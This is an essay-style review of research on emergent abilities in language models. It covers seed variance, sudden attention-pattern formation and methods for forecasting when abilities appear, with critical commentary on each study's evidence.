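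Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a network with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare letter by letter, using five seeds. Partway through training, the average length of the correct words it produced rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters along an S-shaped curve, while the loss fell smoothly. Hong and Hong argue that their measures are continuous and so avoid the objection of Schaeffer and colleagues. But they count a word as correct only if the whole word appears in the training text, which is a form of exact match. If a model's accuracy on each letter rose from 50 to 80 percent, its accuracy on a given three-letter word would rise from 13 to 51 percent. Gradual progress on letters could therefore produce much of the S-shape. They also use "phase transition" loosely, since the strict sense requires an infinite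 limit, which doesn't apply to a network this small.

### Ten seeds for each size of Pythia

Michaud and colleagues noted that a sudden drop in the loss on one token might be noise, and that repeating the training with other seeds would help to show whether it was. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ten seeds for each of five Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each task was a single prompt with one correct next token. In the copying task, the model saw a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, which it had to supply. The other tasks included continuing a numbered list and identifying which of two people in a sentence had received something. An ability counted as present when the correct token was the model's most likely prediction.

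Larger models acquired the abilities earlier on average. On the copying task, all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million succeeded, but some smaller models never did. Models of the same size learned the task at very different times. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply from one checkpoint to the next.

It is hard to say how sharp these leaps are, because after the first 1,000 steps the Pythia developers saved a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps. Pythia models saw about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, so checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart. A leap between steps 50,000 and 51,000 took at most 2 percent more training, which is sharp by most standards, but one between steps 1,000 and 2,000 might have taken a doubling of training.

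Probability is also an S-shaped function of the raw scores that a network calculates for each token, so a steady change in those scores moves the probability fastest in the middle of its range. This effect alone would not produce a jump within one interval, because going from 5 to 80 percent requires the odds on the correct token to rise 76-fold, mostly between the two checkpoints.

To investigate the cause of the leaps, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint without an ability to the first one with it. Each attention head in a model has an attention pattern, a table of weights that determine how much information each token takes from the others. They ran the earlier model with one head's pattern replaced by the later model's, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads together recovered most of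 the later model's performance. On the copying task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied.

The rest of the earlier model could therefore already use the right information once attention was directed to the right place. This is strong evidence that the missing part was the attention patterns. It doesn't show how quickly the patterns formed, because the same gap of up to 1,000 steps separates the two models.

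Different prompts for the same task also became solvable at different times, even within one model. The score on a test that averages over many prompts would therefore rise more gradually than the score on any one prompt. Averaging also evens out much of the luck in when a model learns each prompt. This may be why Oskar van der Wal and colleagues (2025), whose work Barez and colleagues summarise, found that abilities generally appear at similar stages across seeds, although some runs differ substantially.

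### Two clusters of outcomes

Ten seeds are enough to show that luck matters but too few to show how outcomes are distributed. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks with 200 or more seeds at each size. In one task, they trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, networks that mostly failed and networks that did well, with few in between.

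Larger networks were more likely to end up in the successful cluster. The share of runs with more than 20 percent accuracy rose gradually with size across most network sizes, as did the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success at a particular size.

This matters because developers usually train one model per size. Suppose that a successful model scores 90 percent and a failed one scores 0, and that the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. The average score over many seeds then rises evenly, from 9 to 27, 45, 63 and 81 percent. But a developer who trains one model at each size sees only scores of 0 or 90 percent. In 57 percent of such series, the score jumps once from 0 to 90 and stays there. Almost all the others go up and down, for instance 0, 90, 0, 90, 90. Using the same seed at every size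 doesn't help, because it produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the clusters, because the results on the addition task still formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues rescored the networks by their continuous metric, the largest loss on any token of each answer. So rescoring doesn't always remove a jump, though the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues might suggest that it does. The size at which one series of models jumps also isn't a fixed threshold for the ability, since with another seed the models could have succeeded at a smaller size or kept failing until a larger one.

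A different kind of threshold remains. On a task where networks had to count further than they had in training, no one-layer network succeeded, however wide it was. On the addition task, a cluster of highly successful runs appeared abruptly once networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity the task requires. It can be well below the size at which most runs succeed, and a single run per size would usually miss it.

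Luck can also make larger models look worse. On the counting task, as networks became wider, average accuracy fell over part of the range because fewer runs succeeded, and then recovered. The successful runs kept improving throughout.

### The Qwen2.5 experiment

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The main text reports 80 random restarts for each mixture.

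When exam questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10 percent, they split into two clusters, one near zero and one at 25 percent or more. Above 20 percent, every run scored about 25 percent or better. The larger model was more reliable, and all its runs scored roughly 25 percent or better when questions made up 10 percent of the mixture. At that mixture, the smaller models also formed separate clusters by their loss on the correct answers, and a statistical test indicated that this was very unlikely to be chance. Their loss on the training text, however, formed a single smooth group.

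The result comes from real language models, which makes it more relevant than one from a toy task. However, guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so a model that scores near zero isn't producing valid answers. The two clusters mainly separate models that had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question from models that hadn't, and are little evidence of how well the models knew the subjects.

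The comparison of sizes is also weaker than it looks, because it covers only two sizes and an appendix gives 20 restarts per mixture for the larger model instead of 80. If all 80 runs succeed, we can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 4 percent. With 20 runs, that limit rises to about 14 percent.

A third experiment shows that a larger model can be more consistent within each run and still vary between runs. Small networks learned to turn English statements into questions. For "The boy who is tired can swim", the correct rule moves the main verb, giving "Can the boy who is tired swim?" A simpler but wrong rule moves the first verb, "is". Both rules fitted the training questions, but only the correct one fitted the test questions. Three-layer networks scored around 70 percent and seemed to mix the rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100 percent and some scored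 0, because each had settled on one rule.

### Why an attention pattern can form suddenly

To find out what makes an attention pattern hard to learn, Baherwani and colleagues built tasks for which they knew the right pattern. In one, a network saw 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each showing whether the number of ones among three particular input bits was odd or even. The loss stayed flat for long stretches, then dropped sharply when the network learned which input bits determined one of the outputs. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the right pattern from the start, the plateaus disappeared and the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

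Parity explains much of this. As with Bar-Yam's three bits, the relevant bits are informative only when considered together, so a network that uses just two of the three gets no benefit and little training signal that it is close. The number of patterns to search also matters. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8, and only one way to choose all 16. Baherwani and colleagues found that patterns with an intermediate number of relevant bits were the hardest to learn, and that with 32 bits the network learned almost none but the simplest patterns within 10,000 steps.

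Longer inputs had a similar effect even when the pattern was simple. In another task, each output depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row of a grid. As the rows grew longer, the learning curves changed from smooth to abrupt. With rows of 512 cells, the network made no progress unless the researchers biased its attention.

Lavie and colleagues mathematically derive a sudden change in an even simpler case, where a single attention head has to copy the previous token, the first half of what an induction head does. They reduce all possible attention patterns to two quantities, one for attending equally to every token and the other for attending only to the previous one. We can picture the result as a landscape where lower points are better compromises between fitting the data and keeping the weights small.

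With softmax attention, the kind in most language models, the weights on the tokens are positive and add up to 1. The landscape then has one valley for uniform attention and another for copying. More training data lowers the copying valley, which becomes the deeper one at about 300 training sequences, so the best solution jumps from uniform attention to copying. With linear attention, which uses the raw scores, the network first learns to attend to everything equally and then shifts gradually towards copying. Networks trained in the ordinary way followed both predictions closely. The theory also predicts that doubling the sequence length from 25 to 50 tokens would nearly triple the data needed for the jump.

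The jump occurs as the amount of training data increases, with a separate network trained for each amount, so the theory doesn't directly describe a sudden change during one run. A true discontinuity appears only in the limit of infinite size. The derivation also assumes random tokens and a single layer. Still, it establishes that the form of attention can determine whether a network acquires the same ability gradually or abruptly.

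By Rueger's criterion of novelty, the gradual change with linear attention would be novel and the abrupt change with softmax attention merely resultant, though neither literature makes this comparison. The criterion depends on whether the topology of a system's possible motions changes. Here, the system can be pictured as a ball rolling downhill on each landscape, although real training doesn't follow these slopes exactly. With linear attention, the start of uniform attention turns one valley into two, which changes the topology even though the lowest point moves only gradually. With softmax attention, both valleys exist just before and just after the jump, so the topology stays the same while the best solution changes abruptly.

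### From small models to large ones

These experiments include several clear cases in small networks where a jump remains under a continuous metric, and one would be enough to refute the claim that such a metric always removes it. Small models also allow tests that would be impractical at full size, such as training 200 copies of a model or comparing its attention with a pattern known in advance to be correct.

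We can't tell from experiments on toy tasks how many of the jumps reported for large models have the same cause. These tasks often depend on a single rule or pattern that is of little use until the model has learned all of it, which makes a sudden gain much more likely than on an exam such as MMLU, where the score averages over thousands of questions. Baherwani and colleagues limit their conclusions about language models to elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

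It is also unclear how much luck matters for the largest models. On any one task it seems to matter less as models grow, as with the Pythia models on copying and Qwen2.5 on exam questions, though ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26 percent. But larger models are also tested on harder tasks, where success may depend on the seed, as it does for a 14-million-parameter model on copying. Since developers rarely train their largest models more than once, a jump between two of them could reflect a lucky or unlucky run, or a real difference in what the two sizes can learn. The most practical check is to train the smaller model several more times, which costs less than repeating the larger one and would show whether the smaller model could already learn the ability.

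## Whether an onset can be predicted

A sharp rise can be easier to predict than a gradual one. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained small networks that abruptly gained the ability to copy a repeated sequence. An internal change typically came 975 training steps earlier, and Howe used it to forecast the gain. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, in a format where accuracy improves gradually with scale. Their forecasts for two larger models were off by about 17 percent of the true score.

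Forecasting is much easier once scores have begun to climb. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success on programming problems from models that had used a thousandth of the compute. If every existing model scores at chance, the case Wei and colleagues called unpredictable, there is no trend to extrapolate, and a forecaster needs some other measurement.

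### Counting very rare successes

A score of zero may only mean that nobody has asked often enough. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, therefore let a model try each question up to about 100,000 times. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample answers to a question until one or two of them pass.
2. Divide the number of passes by the number of attempts. A model that first succeeds on its 20,000th attempt has an estimated success rate of 0.005 percent.
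3. Do this for every question and for models of several sizes.
4. Fit a curve to the success rates and extend it to a larger model.

The curve is

$$P(N) = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $c$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. It follows if the loss on each token of the answer falls towards zero along a power law with the same exponent. Under this formula, the logarithm of the success rate shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in size. If the factor is one half and a model with 100 million parameters succeeds 0.01 percent of the time, the rate is 1 percent at a billion parameters, 10 percent at 10 billion and 32 percent at 100 billion.

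Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used all but the largest to forecast the largest one's performance. They fitted either one curve to the whole test or a separate curve to each question, also using the loss on the hardest questions.

| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast, one curve | Forecast, curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems, models trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
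| Python problems, models trained on code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Questions about dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The best forecast was within 0.05 percent of the true rate. On the emoji task, a standard example of emergence, the same method was 19 percent too high. These early results were useful, but the target model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model in the fit. It also still failed at least 94 percent of the time on every task, so the results do not show that the method can forecast when success stops being rare.

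On five of eight other tasks, which required models to follow unusual patterns in the prompt, success grew faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain two mechanisms for the same task. For example, in four models, each ten times the size of the last, one mechanism might succeed 0.03, 0.17, 0.64 and 1.8 percent of the time. The other might almost never succeed in the two smallest models, then succeed 0.2 percent of the time in the third and 20 percent in the fourth. If each model does as well as its better mechanism, results from the first three reflect only the first mechanism, and a forecaster would expect the fourth to succeed 1.8 percent of the time instead of 20.

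Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this explanation is thin. The two-mechanism curve fitted the data better, but it has four constants instead of two. They do prove that needing several reasoning steps can't explain the acceleration, because if each step follows the formula, the combined success rate grows more slowly than the formula predicts.

### Bringing the onset forward by finetuning

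Repeated sampling doesn't help when a random guess often succeeds, as on a multiple-choice test. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used the fact that a model too weak to do a task from a few examples in the prompt may manage it after finetuning, which is further training on that task. More finetuning examples move the onset to weaker models. Snell and colleagues measured this shift and ran it backwards:

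1. Take checkpoints of a small model that all score near chance when prompted.
2. Finetune each checkpoint on different numbers of examples, and record where scores begin to rise.
3. Fit a curve that relates the onset to the number of examples.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They fitted the score as

$$\text{score} = A\max\bigl(E(D) - L,\ 0\bigr) + B, \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

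where $L$ is the pre-training loss, $D$ is the number of finetuning examples and $E(D)$ is the loss at which the score starts to rise. The other letters are fitted constants.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of the OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against the models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the forecast loss at onset was within 0.1 of the true value. They then left out the strongest checkpoints to see how early they could forecast the onset. On MMLU and the GSM8K maths problems, models with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the onset were enough. CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, required models with about half the compute needed.

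A margin of 0.1 is wide for this purpose. Under the compute law of Kaplan and colleagues, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes nearly three times as much compute, which is more than the whole lead on CommonsenseQA and CoLA. Many of the errors were much smaller than the margin, so the method is informative, but a forecast with an error just under 0.1 would not have been much use.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test. The three LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16 percent of its problems. They estimated that the onset for models trained on the same data would come at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because there was no larger LLaMA 2 model.

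### From compute to loss to score

Bhagia and colleagues used a two-stage fit. In the first stage, they predicted the loss on the correct answers to a task from the number of parameters and training tokens, using the same kind of formula as Hoffmann and colleagues. In the second, they converted this loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

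They fitted both stages to 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then forecast the performance of two larger ones, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Training all the small models took about 1 percent of the compute used to train the two larger ones. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points on four of eight tasks, including MMLU, and the average error over all eight was about 4 points.

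The targets used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest of the small models, which is an impressive range. But Bhagia and colleagues removed the hardest part of the problem by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the full text of each answer. When a model instead has to choose a letter from A to D, the ability appears only at several billion parameters, so small models would have provided little signal for fitting the S-shaped curve.

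Errors can also grow between the stages. If accuracy rises by 2 points for every 0.01 that the loss falls, a loss forecast that is off by 0.05 puts the accuracy off by 10 points. Krajewski and colleagues therefore skip the loss and relate accuracy $Q$ directly to compute $C$:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Krajewski and colleagues predicted benchmark accuracy directly from compute, without first predicting the loss. Their formula has the same shape as that of Hu and colleagues, with an adjustment for guessing on multiple-choice tests. For models that used up to 6.7 times more compute than those in the fit, the average error on twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points. They found that this worked better than a two-stage fit, which predicts the loss first. Bhagia and colleagues had found errors of more than 30 points when they tried a direct fit, but they used a different formula and extrapolated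 much further, so the two results don't settle which approach is better in general.

The direct fit doesn't predict an onset from runs that score near chance either. Krajewski and colleagues left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores were too noisy.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Predicting whether a model will answer a multiple-choice question correctly requires knowing how much probability it will give to each wrong option, as well as to the correct one. A model that gives the correct option 0.4 answers correctly if each of the three wrong options gets 0.2, but incorrectly if one of them gets 0.6.

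In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed that the link between scores and scale weakens under some scoring methods. They used five model families and twelve benchmarks, and for each question calculated how closely the score tracked training compute. On ARC-Challenge, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written. That share fell to about 40 percent when they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for the available options. It was no higher for the Brier score, and lower for accuracy.

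Part of the last drop comes from how they measured it. If only the largest tenth of models get a question right, accuracy on it has a rank correlation with compute of about 0.52, even though accuracy never falls as compute increases. This can't explain the fall from 90 to 40 percent, because both scores are continuous.

Larger models often give more probability to the wrong options as well as the correct one, perhaps because they learn what a plausible answer looks like. If the probability of the correct option rises from 0.001 to 0.01 while that of a wrong one rises from 0.002 to 0.02, the correct option has become ten times as likely, but the model still gives the wrong answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest forecasting every wrong option on every question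 separately, but leave open whether this can be done accurately.

### How often the trends hold

A prediction method that works on a few benchmarks may fail on most others. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

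The trends also depended on the set-up. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one group's experiments and followed a clean trend in another's, where the questions had a different number of options. The trend in BoolQ scores was not visible in one set of models because their losses were too similar.

The 39 percent figure is a good reason to check that a trend exists before extending it, but it is not the share of all abilities that could be forecast. An S-shaped curve fits the tasks with sudden breakthroughs better than a straight line does, and a wider range of models might reveal trends on other tasks.

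Instead of choosing a formula, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a network to extrapolate accuracy, using 9,504 accuracy curves from 144 training runs and 66 tasks. The network takes the scores from the first 20 percent of a new run, along with the model's probabilities on a sample of text, and predicts the remaining scores. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for S-shaped curves, even though the S-shaped curves used the true future loss. The network also did well on tasks that were not in its training data.

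The network forecasts a range as well as a single score. Its 80 percent ranges contained 77.6 percent of the actual scores, so they were only slightly too narrow. In predicting which of two runs would finish with the better score, it was right 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the S-shaped curves.

A small average error doesn't show that the network can predict when an onset will occur. If a score stays at 25 percent for the first nine tenths of the forecast period and then rises to 45 percent, a forecast of no change misses the onset but has an average error of at most 2 points.

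### Forecasting the onset in a single training run

Howe directly tested whether onset dates can be predicted, but only for copying by induction heads in two-layer networks. Before an induction head forms, another attention head usually learns to attend to the previous token. Howe forecast the onset from the time when this precursor's score reached 0.10.

In 30 runs that differed only in their seed, the ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Runs with an earlier alarm from the precursor almost always had an earlier onset (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but typically gave only 50 steps' warning, compared with 975 for the precursor.

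Howe used half the runs to set a prediction interval, from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The onsets in the other 15 runs all fell inside it. Howe then publicly committed to the rule before training two new kinds of network. The interval contained all 10 onsets in wider networks with less repetition in their training text, and 9 of 10 in networks trained on a different artificial language.

To measure false alarms, Howe also needed blocked runs, in which the ability could never appear. Some networks trained on text without repetition, and others had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head. The rule raised no false alarms on these. But in a language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, it raised a false alarm on all 10 blocked runs. These false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early improvement in copying at the same time as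 the precursor. With this stricter rule applied where it was needed, none of the 33 blocked runs produced a false alarm, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 percent.

The fixed delay failed when Howe changed the training settings. Halving the learning rate, for example, made the gap between alarm and onset 2.27 times longer. Across 80 runs, the onset came at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. Howe set a new interval, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, and it contained all five onsets in a further test. This rule is more general but less precise. An alarm at step 5,000 gives a window of 1,250 steps instead of 300.

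These are real forecasts with a record of hits and false alarms, which most earlier work on warning signs lacked. Howe lists four obstacles to using them on frontier models:

- Nobody knows the precursors of most abilities that developers worry about.
- Developers train a frontier model once and have no blocked runs with which to measure false alarms.
- A change in the training recipe can invalidate the calibration.
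- Nobody has explained the ratio of 1.19, so it may differ for other abilities or architectures.

### What a smooth metric gives a forecaster

A forecaster can extrapolate a continuous metric that improves before any answer is exactly right, but the date of exact success can remain very uncertain even if the curve is perfectly smooth.

Suppose again that answers have five tokens with independent errors. To go from getting 0.25 percent of answers exactly right to getting 50 percent, a model must reduce its loss per token from 1.2 to about 0.14. If loss falls as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.30, the model must be about 1,300 times larger. It must be 480 times larger if the exponent is 0.35, and 5,600 times larger if it is 0.25. If the largest models grew tenfold every two years, the forecasts from these last two exponents would be about two years apart.

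Small errors in the fit therefore matter a great deal. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the same scaling law to several independent samples, each made up of 128 training runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data points but diverged when extended far beyond them, mainly because their estimates of the lowest achievable loss varied so much.

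The forecaster also has to know how the smooth metric relates to success. This is harder for a programming problem than for an addition problem, because many different programs can be correct, so the probability of one reference solution doesn't give the success rate. Hu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by measuring successes directly, but a second mechanism that works only in larger models could still make their forecast wrong.

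A developer may be able to choose between two model designs without predicting when either will gain a given ability. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss on the same training data have equal ability, and Lourie and colleagues apply this finding to models of different designs. If it holds across designs, the design that reaches each loss with less compute will also reach each ability with less compute.
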